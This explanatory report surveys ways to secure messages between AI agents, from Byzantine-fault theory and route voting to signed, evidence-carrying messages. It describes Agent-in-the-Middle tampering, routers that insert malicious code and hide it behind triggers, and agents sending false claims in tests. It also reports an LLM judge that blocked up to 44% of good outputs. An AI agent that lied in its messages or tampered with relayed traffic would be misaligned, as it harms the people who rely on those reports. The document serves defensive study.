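The earlier theorem on hope chains shows why t + 1 separate chains are enough for belief. The other t routes ensure enough true copies arrive even if the bad relays change or drop theirs. B must also know which route delivered each copy, or one bad relay could pass off three copies as coming from separate routes. *On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* (2025) therefore states the classical condition for networks with reliable, authenticated links.

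With only 2t routes, the intruder can make half the copies disagree with the other half. Suppose one of two relays is bad. If B receives one "go" and one "hold", B can't tell from the copies which word A sent. A longer conversation doesn't help, because the bad relay can simulate the exchange it would have carried if A had sent the other word. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited* (Desmedt and Wang, 2018) cites a proof by Franklin and Wright that no method over 2t two-way routes can guarantee a failure rate below one quarter when there are two possible messages. This limit approaches one half as the number of possible messages grows.

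Relays that can only destroy messages are easier to handle. Only one copy has to get through, so t + 1 routes are enough. In lecture slides, the cryptographer Yvo Desmedt traces this problem to the First World War, when the cable ship Telconia lifted Germany's overseas telegraph cables from the bed of the North Sea.

Sending plain copies also gives more relays a chance to read the message. In *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission*, Dolev, Dwork and colleagues (1993) showed how many routes A needs to stop t bad relays from changing the message or learning anything about it. A needs 3t + 1 routes when messages travel only from A to B, and 2t + 1 when B can also reply.

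*Secret sharing* shows why one-way secrecy takes a fourth relay when t is 1. A turns its message into a number and picks a random straight line whose height at zero is that number. It then sends each relay the line's height at a different point. The arithmetic wraps round, like the hours on a clock, so a single height reveals nothing about the message. Any two correct heights fix the line. If one of four relays changes its height, the other three still lie on the true line, while any line through the false height passes through at most one of the correct heights, so B can identify the true line. With three relays, B could tell that the heights don't all lie on one line, but it would have to write back to A to find out which was false.

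The data centres could use this method to send the secret key for Varghese and Lynch's randomised rule, which fails if the intruder reads the key. Four one-way relays would hide the key, without encryption, from an intruder that controls one of them.

### When a different relay misbehaves at each stage

An intruder may also move while the message is on its way. *Robust Communication on Networks* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2020) assumes that at most one relay misbehaves at each stage of the communication, but that it can be a different relay each time. Three routes and a majority vote still work if each route has only one relay, but the paper's example shows that they no longer work when each route has two relays in a row.

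Suppose A sends B a message giving the starting time of the repair. Relays 1, 2 and 3 receive the message from A and pass it to relays 4, 5 and 6 respectively, which deliver it to B.

| A sends | First stage | Second stage | B receives from relays 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two o'clock | Relay 1 changes it to three | Relay 5 changes it to four | Three, four, two |
| Three o'clock | Relay 3 changes it to two | Relay 5 changes it to four | Three, four, two |

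In both cases, only one relay misbehaved at each stage, yet B receives the same three reports, which Laclau and colleagues write as (m′, m″, m). No time appears in a majority of the reports. Any other rule for reading them would also fail, because it would give the same answer in both cases, and that answer would be wrong in at least one.

Adding two more routes, for a total of five, solves the problem. The intruder can spoil at most one route at each of the two stages, so at least three of the five copies arrive intact. By the same reasoning, a majority vote needs 2L + 1 routes when each route has L relays in a row.

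Laclau and colleagues prove that A and B can communicate reliably over just two routes of any length, if the participants can do more than forward private messages. Two routes are also necessary unless A and B have a direct link. With only one, some relay handles everything B receives from A and can imitate any message A might have sent.

Their method relies on *group messages*, each of which acts as a public channel for everyone in the group. The simplest version has two routes with one relay each:

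1. At stage 1, A sends its message to both relays as a group.
2. At each of stages 2 to 6, each relay repeats the message to A and B as a group, along with a new random number.
3. If A hears a relay repeat the wrong message, it sends both relays that relay's name, the stage and the random number. The relays pass this report on at every later stage.
4. If both relays ever repeat the same message at the same stage, B accepts it.
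5. Otherwise, B looks for a relay that has repeated one message at three stages. B accepts that message unless the other relay has, by the last of the three stages, supplied the random number that came with the first.

Suppose A sends "go", relay 1 says "hold" at stages 2, 3 and 4, and relay 2 says "hold" at stages 5 and 6. The relays never agree. Relay 1 has said "hold" three times and relay 2 has said "go" three times. But A heard the false "hold" at stage 2 and reported its random number at stage 3, and relay 2 passed the report to B at stage 4, so B rejects "hold". Relay 1 can't discredit "go" in the same way, because relay 2 sent its random numbers only to A and B.

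A itself could misbehave at one of these later stages and leak a number to relay 1. In that case, both relays must be following the rules at that stage, so their messages match and B accepts the right one. Five stages are enough because, if the relays never match, exactly one of them is truthful at each stage, so one of them is truthful at least three times.

This method also works when relays have interests of their own, a case that the theories of lying and imperfect monitoring left out. B learns the right message no matter what a single relay does at each stage, so no relay gains by misbehaving, whatever its interests.

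The method's drawback is that it can take many rounds, up to 1 + (n − 3)(2n − 3) if the two routes have n participants in total, including A and B. That is 6 rounds for the simplest version and 28 for routes with two relays each, as in the example where the vote failed. Longer routes need repeated blocks of messages, and each block may bring the message only one participant closer to B. Laclau and colleagues were thinking of large companies, and they count more than a hundred meetings in their 28-round example. For software, 28 one-second rounds would take less than half a minute.

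The requirement for group messages is harder to meet. If relay 1 can show "go" to A and "hold" to B with the same random number, A has nothing to report and B can't tell which relay to believe. Laclau and colleagues note that two routes are not enough if participants can send only private messages. A designer would need a channel guaranteed to show A and B the same text, which few relays can provide.

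*Distributed CONGEST Algorithms against Mobile Adversaries* (2023) handles a moving intruder that can corrupt several links at once, up to f in each round. It also extends the method to an intruder that corrupts an average of f links per round.

### Digests and a majority vote

*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) applies the simple majority vote to language-model agents. The system is meant for agents that communicate through outside gateways, which can read and change messages despite transport encryption. Lun and colleagues say digital signatures are the better choice where a company can manage the keys, and offer MIRROR for groups that can't. They don't claim the voting method is new.

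MIRROR uses an odd number of routes, k = 2t + 1, and works as follows:

1. The sending agent writes its message once. A program puts it into a standard form, down to the last byte, and adds a serial number and the time.
2. The program computes a *digest*, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if any part of the message does.
3. It sends the full message and the digest over t + 1 routes, and only the digest over the other t.
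4. The receiving program counts the digests. A route that misses the deadline counts as reporting nothing.
5. If more than half of all k routes report the same digest, the program accepts a full message that matches it. Otherwise it rejects the message.

With five routes, three carry the full message and two carry only the digest. B needs three matching digests. For a 100-kilobyte message, MIRROR sends just over 300 kilobytes, compared with 500 for five full copies.

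Anyone can compute a digest, so it doesn't prove who wrote the message, and a tamperer that changes the text can attach a new digest that matches. B therefore counts how many routes report each digest. If at most t routes are bad, at least t + 1 report the true digest and no more than t report a false one. The tamperer's only other option is to find a different message with the same digest as the true one, which is not practical with SHA-256, the standard method that MIRROR uses. At least one of the t + 1 full copies must also have come over a good route, so B can always recover the message.

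If the tamperer controls t + 1 routes, it can give a false digest a majority. Since only t routes carry just a digest, at least one of the tamperer's routes can also supply the false message.

Lun and colleagues tested MIRROR against their own reconstruction of the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, because the attack's original code is not public. On the MBPP programming problems in AutoGen, with five routes, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two routes and always succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more. As they point out, this follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the program works as intended.

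The comparison with other defences is more informative. Lun and colleagues also had a language model judge each message and block any that looked harmful. The table shows averages over four layouts, in per cent.

| Task and framework | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, judge | Good outputs the judge blocked | Attack success, MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, AutoGen | 60.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
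| Multiple choice, Camel | 30.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP, AutoGen | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MBPP, Camel | 27.5 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval, AutoGen | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval, Camel | 37.0 | 0.0 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The judge stopped nearly every attack, but in Camel it also blocked up to 44.2% of good outputs. It blocked none in AutoGen, so its error rate depends heavily on the system it protects. In a separate test with MetaGPT and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge stopped only some of the attacks and raised token use to 35 times that of the unprotected system. MIRROR stopped all of them and used no extra tokens, because it doesn't use a model to read anything.

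However, the judge's task is harder than MIRROR's. The judge can in principle catch a false message when the tamperer controls every route, or a harmful message from a compromised agent, and MIRROR can catch neither. Lun and colleagues did not compare MIRROR with signatures, which are a closer alternative, and did not measure how much delay MIRROR adds.

The results without a defence also differ from those of He and colleagues. In AutoGen's chain, the reconstructed attack changed only 20.1% of the multiple-choice answers, whereas the original changed 93.1% in biology. In Camel, the reconstructed attack succeeded 89.8% of the time in the chain and 1.4% in the tree, but in AutoGen the chain was the safest of the four layouts. So a designer can't count on a particular layout to resist tampering.

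### Whether the routes are really separate

MIRROR's guarantee holds only if the tamperer controls fewer than half of the routes. If several routes have the same provider, a tamperer who breaks into that provider controls them all. Lun and colleagues call such a set of routes a *shared-failure group* and show that the guarantee depends on the total number of routes in the groups the tamperer has compromised.

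Five routes through one provider offer no more protection than a single route. If the company instead puts two routes with one provider, two with another and one with a third, an intruder in any one provider leaves at least three good routes, which is still a majority. An intruder in any two providers controls at least three routes, so the protection fails.

Suppose an intruder gets into each provider independently on 1% of nights. The table gives the chance that it controls a majority of the routes. The last column adds a 0.1% chance that it gets into a supplier all the providers use.

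| Routes | Independent providers | With a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 route | 1% | 1.1% |
| 5 routes, one provider | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 routes, three providers | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 routes, split 2-2-1 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 routes, five providers | 0.001% | 0.10% |

The 2-2-1 split is no safer against this intruder than three routes with one provider each, because both arrangements fail when two providers fail. Its two extra routes help only when individual routes break down by accident. A shared supplier matters even more, because it removes nearly all the benefit of going from three providers to five, even though the intruder rarely gets into it.

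MIRROR's experiments simulated all five routes within one program, as parallel requests to a single backend, so they don't test whether real routes are independent. Lun and colleagues acknowledge this and consider finding routes that fail independently the most important open problem.

Shared suppliers can be hard to find. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) gives a hypothetical example in which an application keeps copies of its data with two cloud providers that both secretly depend on a third. When the third fails, both copies become unavailable. The contracts that would have revealed the danger are private.

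A failure of this kind occurred on November 18, 2025, when a fault at the network company Cloudflare disrupted the chatbots of two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, among other services (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025). The cause was a change to database permissions, not an attack (Prince, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, 2025). Someone who had chosen OpenAI and Anthropic as independent providers would have had problems with both on the same day. An outage only stops messages from getting through, but an intruder at a shared supplier might be able to rewrite them.

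Gateways to language models are especially hard to check. Wu, Zhao and colleagues studied 20 services that resell access to models in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026). Customers usually can't see where such a service forwards their requests, so two services with different names may both use the same third service without customers knowing. When several intermediaries handle a request, the answer may show that something went wrong without showing where.

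Most of these services probably don't alter the messages they carry. Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup requests and confirmed no case of injected content. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found that nine, or about 2%, inserted malicious code. Two routers used triggers to avoid detection, so a short test could miss some malicious routers.

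The same researchers also set up weakly protected decoys. Other people's traffic soon flowed through them, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that exposed 99 credentials. The researchers conclude that seemingly harmless routers can become part of the same danger. These routers connect agents with models, and the risk could be higher or lower for gateways between agents.

If the relays are language-model agents, using the same model on several routes creates another shared weakness. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Some of this overlap could have come from the first agent handing poor work to the second, but failures were also strongly linked in a pair with no contact. Using models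 from different vendors weakened the link but didn't remove it. These were failures at ordinary tasks, but a text that fools one copy of a model may well fool another.

### Slow routes and missing copies

A bad relay can also drop or delay its copy. MIRROR counts votes against the total number of routes rather than the number of replies, so the tamperer can't get a false message accepted by blocking true copies. Suppose the tamperer controls two of five routes and delays two of the good ones past the deadline. B then receives two false digests and one true one. B would accept the false message if it went by the majority of replies, but it needs three votes out of five, so it rejects both.

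A slow honest route still reduces the number of bad routes A can tolerate. If c of the k routes are bad and f others fail by accident, B is sure to receive the true message only if c + f is less than half of k. Five routes are enough to withstand two bad relays, two accidents, or one of each, but A needs seven to withstand two bad relays and one accident.

A designer can trade integrity against availability by choosing a quorum other than a strict majority. Lun and colleagues say that the two fail at the same point, so the designer doesn't have to make this trade, which is true of a strict majority. The table shows the options for five routes that each carry the full message.

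| Matching copies B needs | Bad routes needed to pass off a false message | Silent routes needed to block a true one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A quorum of two suits a designer who expects many delays and is confident that at most one relay is bad, because B doesn't have to wait for the slow routes. This quorum matches Dolev's rule, described in *Partition Detection in Byzantine Networks* (2024), that a receiver accepts a message as soon as it has arrived over t + 1 disjoint paths, where t is the maximum number of bad relays. With one bad relay and one slow one, this rule needs four routes, whereas a strict majority needs five.

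In the repair, a high quorum protects B from false messages but makes B more likely to reject a true "go", in which case A launches alone. The company has no obvious reason to favour either agent, so a strict majority is a sensible choice.

Lun and colleagues' program also retires any route that disagrees with the majority, and the tamperer can exploit this. Suppose it controls two of five routes and lets them deliver true copies for two nights. Each night it also slows one good route, perhaps by flooding it with traffic, and the program retires that route for missing the vote. If the company has no replacements, B is left with three routes, and the tamperer controls two of them. A safer rule would retire a route only if it reports the same false digest as another, since a delay is not evidence of tampering. Nobody has tested either rule against a tamperer that adapts to it.

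### Honest relays that rewrite, and agents that lie

A vote on digests works only if honest relays leave the message unchanged, but some of them alter it. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) models a relay that uses a language model to shorten each message to at most 120 words, as some systems do to save space. If three honest relays each write their own summary, B will almost certainly receive three different digests and reject them all, even if the summaries mean the same thing. Even one extra space would change a digest. The company must therefore choose relays that forward the text untouched, or have the agents do any shortening before they send the copies.

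The program that puts messages into standard form needs similar care. If A's and B's versions treat dates or accents differently, for example, a message could fail even if no one tampered with it. Lun and colleagues consider the program the most promising target for an attack on MIRROR, but they have not tested such attacks.

The programs that make the copies and count the votes must also run on the agents' own machines. If an outside gateway splits A's message into five copies, an intruder there can change the message before the split, and all five routes will deliver the false version. An intruder in a gateway that counts the votes on B's behalf could likewise pass B a false message.

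Extra routes also do not help if A itself is compromised. A could send different messages to different agents, each over a full set of routes, and every receiver would still see matching copies. To prevent this, the agents have to compare what they received, which is a problem of reaching agreement when some participants are faulty.

### How many routes to use

The table gives the number of routes for each set of assumptions. The numbers apply when A and B are honest and the routes share no relay, provider or other weak point. If some routes do share one, the company should count all of those routes as bad at once.

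| What can go wrong | Method | Routes needed | Smallest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| t relays drop messages | Accept any copy | t + 1 | 2 |
| t fixed relays alter or forge messages | Majority vote | 2t + 1 | 3 |
| As above, and the message must stay secret | Secret sharing, one-way messages | 3t + 1 | 4 |
| As above, and the message must stay secret | Two-way messages | 2t + 1 | 3 |
| t bad routes and f slow ones | Strict majority of all routes | 2(t + f) + 1 | 5, with one of each |
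| t bad routes and f slow ones | Accept t + 1 matching copies | 2t + f + 1 | 4, with one of each |
| One relay at each stage, possibly a different one, with L relays on each route | Majority vote | 2L + 1 | 5, with two relays on each route |
| One relay at each stage, possibly a different one | Group messages and random numbers | 2 | 2, in 28 rounds with two relays on each route |

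## Signing messages and proving what they say

Sending copies over several routes fails once the tamperer controls most of them. With a *digital signature*, B can detect an altered or forged message even if the tamperer controls every route, as long as A's secret key is safe. Groups that can't manage keys can still use MIRROR.

### How B checks a signature

1. A's engineers generate two linked keys. The secret key stays on A's machine, and anyone may have the public key.
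2. They give B the public key over a channel the intruder can't reach, such as the telephone line. If the key came through the relay, an intruder could swap in its own.
3. A's program combines the message with the secret key to produce the signature, a short code that depends on every character of the message.
4. A sends the message and the signature together.
5. B's program checks both against A's public key. The check passes only if someone with the secret key signed exactly this text.

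Lamport and colleagues require that no faulty participant can forge an honest participant's signature and that anyone can check a signature. The first requirement can never be guaranteed, because a signature is only data and a lucky guess might match it, but a designer can make forgery extremely unlikely.

The simple code they suggest for random faults does not protect against deliberate tampering. The sender multiplies the message, written as a number, by a secret odd number K and keeps the remainder after dividing by P, a power of two. If P is 1,024, K is 333 and the message is 7, the signature is 283. A random fault would produce the right signature about once in 1,024 tries, but an intruder that sees 7 and 283 can work out K and then sign anything. Modern signatures use different mathematics, and nobody knows a practical way to work out their secret keys from signed messages.

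The second requirement matters when there are more than two agents. If A and B shared a single secret key, B could check A's messages but could also forge them, so B couldn't prove to a third agent what A had said.

A signature alone doesn't prevent replay, so Lamport and colleagues add a sequence number to ensure that A never signs the same text twice. For the repair, A might sign this:

> To B from A, number 58, 6 December, 01:10. Ticket 4471. I will launch at two o'clock.

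B remembers the highest number it has accepted from A and rejects any message with that number or a lower one. If number 60 arrives after number 58, B also learns that it missed number 59. Because the message names its recipient, the relay can't pass it to another agent as if A had meant it for that agent.

This protection fails if B restarts and loses its memory. To prevent this, B can refuse any message dated before the restart and ask A to send a new one. Comparing dates this way requires the two agents' clocks to agree closely.

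Signatures also reduce the number of routes needed. B can discard an altered copy without comparing it with the others, so altering a signed message has no more effect than dropping it. If t relays are bad, t + 1 routes are enough, instead of the 2t + 1 needed for a majority vote.

### Three agents and one traitor

Agents that must agree even though some of them may be faulty face the *Byzantine Generals Problem*. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. Lamport and colleagues set two conditions:

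- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

Suppose the company adds a third data centre, run by agent C, and A now orders the other two to launch or hold. The agents have direct, reliable links and always know who sent a message, but they don't sign their messages. B and C tell each other what A said.

| Night | Traitor | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B |
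|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | "Launch" | "Launch" | "A said hold" |
| Second | A | "Launch" | "Hold" | "A said hold" |

On the first night A is loyal, so B must launch. B receives the same two messages on the second night, so it must launch then too. By the same reasoning, C must hold whenever A tells it to hold, whatever B reports. So on the second night B launches while C holds, which breaks the first condition. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust such informal arguments, and cite the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues for a rigorous proof.

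The result for three agents extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let 3m agents cope with m traitors. Three agents could then use it by each running the programs of m of the 3m agents. A single traitor among the three would control only m programs, so the method would work, which contradicts the result. A group therefore needs at least 3m + 1 agents to cope with m traitors.

Four agents can agree on an order despite one traitor among them. The commander sends its order to three lieutenants, who tell one another what they received. Each then follows the majority, or holds if there is none. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has at least two correct reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they get the same three reports and make the same choice.

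This takes nine messages. The full method for two traitors among seven agents takes 156, although the agents could combine some of them. Lamport and colleagues prove that even approximate agreement, where every loyal agent acts within ten minutes of the others, takes more than 3m agents when m of them are traitors.

### How signatures remove the limit

With signatures, three agents are enough. On the first night, C can't show B a "hold" with A's signature, so B launches. On the second night, B and C exchange the orders they received and find that A signed both "launch" and "hold". This proves that A is faulty, so both follow the agreed default and hold.

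With more traitors, each lieutenant adds its own signature to any new order and passes it on, until the order carries m + 1 signatures. This method depends on time limits. Suppose a message takes at most 5 seconds and the agents' clocks differ by at most 1 second. An order with one signature must then arrive within 6 seconds of the start, an order with two within 12 seconds, and an order with three within 18 seconds.

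Suppose A and a fourth agent, D, are both traitors, so m is 2. A sends "launch" to B and C, but gives D a signed "hold" to reveal at the last moment.

- If D shows it to B just before 12 seconds, it carries two signatures, A's and D's. B adds its own and sends it to C, which receives it before 18 seconds. Both now have the two orders.
- If D waits longer, B rejects the order because it needs a third signature. D can get one only from B or C, and whichever agent signed it would already have passed it on.

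This works for any number of agents. Lamport's note on the paper by Pease and colleagues gives a different figure, 2m + 1, which is the number of agents needed to guarantee that the honest ones outnumber up to m traitors. That matters if the group decides by majority vote.

Signatures also reduce the harm a failed line can do. Lamport and colleagues have to count a failed line as another traitor when messages are unsigned, but a line that can't forge signed messages is no worse than a missing one. The loyal agents then only need to stay connected through working links. The time limits still assume a maximum delay, so a tamperer that can delay messages between loyal agents beyond that maximum can make them disagree without forging a signature.

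### Agents that deviate only for gain

Unlike traitors, who may do anything, other agents might break the rules only when it benefits them. Suppose the agents running several data centres must decide which centre goes offline for maintenance. Each agent knows its own centre's load and would rather its centre not be chosen. A trusted scheduler, or *mediator*, could collect the loads in private and tell each agent what to do. The agents may be able to get the same result without the scheduler by sending messages to each other, which game theorists call *cheap talk*.

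Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern gave conditions for this in 2006. A plan is *(k, t)-robust* if, roughly, it tolerates up to k agents that deviate together for gain and up to t others whose aims are unknown and may be malicious. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) that the limits can't be improved in general. The table gives the main limits for a group of n agents.

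| What the agents have | Condition | Smallest group, k = 1 and t = 1 | Smallest group, k = 1 and t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 7 | 10 |
| A punishment and known payoffs | n > 2k + 3t | 6 | 9 |
| A broadcast channel | n > 2k + 2t | 5 | 7 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 5 | 8 |
| Cryptography and trusted public keys | n > k + t | 3 | 4 |

The agents replace the mediator exactly in the first two rows and approximately in the others, where an agent can still gain a small amount by deviating. A *punishment* lets the rest of the group leave everyone worse off than under the plan. It restrains agents that deviate for gain, but a malicious agent may not care about being worse off, which is why the second row requires fewer agents per unit of k but not per unit of t.

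With no self-interested agents (k = 0), the first row becomes n > 3t, the same limit as in the Byzantine Generals Problem. With trusted public keys (the last row), each self-interested or malicious agent adds only one to the required group size. If agents use cryptography without such keys, each malicious agent still adds three.

If n is 3k + 3t or less, the agents can't in general replace the mediator exactly within any fixed number of rounds. For three agents, one of which may deviate for gain, the average time can be constant, but no limit on time holds for every run. A group with a deadline may therefore need to accept an approximate replacement.

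These are worst-case results. Below each limit, there is at least one game for which no method works, but a particular group's game may be easier. More importantly for tampering, Abraham and colleagues assume that nobody can intercept the messages between agents. Encryption and signatures would bring the data centres close to meeting this assumption, but a relay could still drop messages. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents must now trust whoever vouches for the public keys instead of the mediator.

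### What a valid signature leaves open

The relay can still drop or delay signed messages, so an agent that sends the last message of a plan risks launching alone. Signatures also don't protect against stolen keys, because anyone who has A's secret key can sign messages that B will accept as A's. Once the company discovers the theft, it has to replace the key and recheck whatever B has accepted since the theft, but it may not know when the theft happened.

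A signature also doesn't protect against a compromised or dishonest A, as in the earlier case of the planted request to take B's database offline.

A signature makes a lie easier to trace. If A signs its load reports in the spare-machines example, B can discard any that the relay has replaced. Any false report with a valid signature came from A's machine or from someone with A's key. A can then blame the relay for a missing report but not for a false one, although it could still claim a software fault or a stolen key.

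But B discovers such a lie only if it can later check the facts. It would be better to have evidence before acting.

### A refund request that carries evidence

*Proof-Carrying Messages* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol, PCM, for attaching such evidence, and illustrates it with a refund. A customer-service agent asks a payments agent to refund $120 on order 81. The customer-service agent says that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that it fetched the order from the company's server. It may have invented any of this, or an instruction hidden in a web page may have misled it. Its signature would prove only that it made the claims.

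PCM therefore takes the signing keys away from the agent:

1. The service agent's tool calls go through a *signer*, a separate program that holds all the keys. The signer records each call in a log that the agent can't write to. For important calls, another program runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer.
2. When the agent sends its request, it attaches the log records that support each claim. The signer then signs the whole message in the agent's name.
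3. The payments agent's software checks the signature and the records without contacting anyone. It marks each claim as *proven*, *unproven* or *failed*.

The log is a *Merkle tree*, in which the program combines the digests of the records in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one digest covers every record. The signer signs that digest. To show that a record is in a log of a million, the sender needs to supply only about 20 digests.

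An agent's claim counts as proven only if someone else wrote the record that supports it. If the agent reported a test result itself, the result is unproven, even though the log contains the report.

Approvals need extra care because the agent names its own calls. It could give a request to read a file the label "refund-81-approved" and get Alice to approve that request. PCM therefore requires linked records of Alice's answer, the question she answered, and the action the question concerned. The receiver can also require that the approval cover the present request. Ghosh added this check after an approval for a $5 refund got a $50 refund accepted in a test.

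The agent also needs permission to make the request. Alice approves the exact terms, such as at most $200, on order 81, for one hour. If she allows the agent to pass the permission on, the agent can narrow its terms but not widen them. A second agent could receive a limit of $150, but not a limit of $250, a different order or a later expiry time. The signer checks that the terms follow this rule before it signs each step, and the receiver checks the whole chain of permissions again.

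Ghosh's demonstration gives these outcomes:

| What the service agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests $120 with the records of Alice's approval | Accepted |
| Adds "the tests passed" without evidence | Accepted, with that claim marked unproven |
| Changes the digest of one record | Rejected |
| Requests $500 | Rejected, because it exceeds $200 |
| Asks the signer to sign as the payments agent | The signer refuses |

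A receiver should treat an unproven claim as only the sender's word. If the payments agent must not pay before the tests pass, its software needs a strict setting that rejects the second message.

### How PCM performed

Ghosh generated 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies of 16 kinds. The other rows in the table are models that Ghosh built from published specifications, including the one for Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents.

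| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| A2A with a signed identity card | 712 |
| Sender's signature on each web request, with replay checks | 682 |
| Receipts showing that records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed permissions for purchases (AP2) | 504 |
| The previous three together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 of the lies and marked another 76 as unproven. The ten it accepted all relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the software had failed its tests after a later code change. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file it had since overwritten.

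Two of the four hypotheses that Ghosh set in advance failed. PCM was supposed to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence. It proved 76 of the 78 such claims, or 97.4%. In the two misses, the agent had reached a website, but the site returned "not found" and the log recorded a failure. The other two hypotheses held. No claim backed only by the agent's own report counted as proven, and two separately written checking programs gave the same results for all 926 messages.

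The comparison with the other protocols is less informative than it looks. Plain A2A checks nothing in these messages, so it had to accept every lie, and AP2 was designed for purchases, not test results. Ghosh also chose the kinds of lie and improved PCM between runs. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, and 13 of those 23 did not involve outdated evidence. The final figures therefore show that the repairs worked, but not how PCM would handle a lie nobody has thought of.

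More generally, adding more signatures doesn't help much if none of them connects a claim to a record that someone else wrote. False claims that cited true records passed the log receipt check, and a lying sender signed its own false claims.

Ghosh lists several gaps:

- Everything depends on the signer. Whoever steals its key can forge messages, permissions and log records.
- A proof shows that something happened, not that it is still true. A receiver can refuse old evidence, or check a file's digest itself.
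- The sender chooses which records to show, so PCM can't prove that something did *not* happen.
- Nobody can revoke a permission early. The signer limits Alice's permissions to 24 hours for this reason.
- A misled agent can still request anything its permissions allow.
- A test command can succeed without testing anything useful.

The overhead is modest. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes and takes about a millisecond to check, although the sender may wait about a second for the log to update.

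PCM fits the refund better than the repair. It has only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a server, and that it wrote a file. All four are about past events, so none covers a promise such as "I will launch." PCM could prove that an engineer approved tonight's repair, but an A that plans to hold would still gain a point by saying it will launch. A record that A had already scheduled the repair would be better evidence than a promise. Proving this would require a new type of claim, and A could still cancel the repair after sending the proof.

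### What A2A and MCP sign

The two best-known standard protocols, A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), mostly protect the connection rather than the messages themselves.

In A2A, each agent publishes an *Agent Card*. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines this as a document describing the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, version 1.0 allows the publisher to sign the card, and clients should verify any signature. In AG2, a software framework that supports A2A, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately.

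Signing a card helps guard against tampering. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that someone who alters a card could send an agent's calls to a different machine or remove a login requirement. The client still has to decide whose keys to trust, since an attacker can sign a false card with its own key.

But the signature covers only the card. It can help A find B's correct address, but it can't show whether the relay changed tonight's "I will launch". Red Hat (2025) explains that A2A handles an agent's identity in the web request that carries a message, not in the message itself. If A's request ends at the relay and the relay sends B a new one, the connection B receives identifies the relay rather than A.

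MCP's November 2025 version makes authorization optional and applies it at the level of the connection (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025). The July 2026 revision tightened the login rules. For instance, it requires clients to check which authorization server a response names, if it names one (Model Context Protocol, changelog, 2026). Authorization protects access to a server but doesn't sign the messages.

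Signatures on individual MCP messages are still a proposal. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) would add them, along with replay protection and signed tool descriptions. Sharif submitted the draft to the IETF, an internet standards body, in March and a revised version in August, after the July revision of MCP came out.

| What B wants to know | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who is connecting? | Credentials in each web request | Optional authorization |
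| Is the other side's description genuine? | Signed card allowed, not required | Proposed in Sharif's draft |
| Has anyone changed this message since A wrote it? | No signature on ordinary messages | Proposed in Sharif's draft |
| Is what the message says true? | No check | No check |

Other designs offer more protection. Ghosh reports that another protocol, ANP, signs each request with the sender's key and guards against replay, but that this doesn't prove the sender has authority to make the request. AGNTCY's *A2A over SLIM* describes an experimental alternative to ordinary web connections for A2A, with messages encrypted end to end.

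The company can also add its own protection without waiting for the standards to change. A can put the signed text inside an ordinary A2A or MCP message. The signature stays valid as long as the relay forwards that text unchanged. PCM's draft rules for both protocols work this way. B's software must ignore any instruction outside the signed part, because the relay could have added it.

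## Checking content and responding to suspicion

If A is compromised, it can sign a false message and send it over every route, so B may also need to judge the message's content. B can check for claims that conflict with other evidence, or limit how much any single message affects its decision. Either way, B will sometimes suspect a genuine message, and a poor response to suspicion can do more harm than the tampering.

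### Deciding from subsets of the messages

Early work on this problem used agents that learn from rewards by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) built a filter that picks out suspicious messages and reconstructs their likely original content. They warn that such a filter can quickly become ineffective once attackers know about it, so they also trained the attacker and the filter against each other.

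*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence that doesn't need to spot the altered messages. It assumes that the tamperer can rewrite fewer than half of the messages an agent receives. In training, the agent learns to act on a few messages chosen at random. In use, a program runs the agent on every subset of that size and chooses the most common action, or the median if the action is a number, such as a speed.

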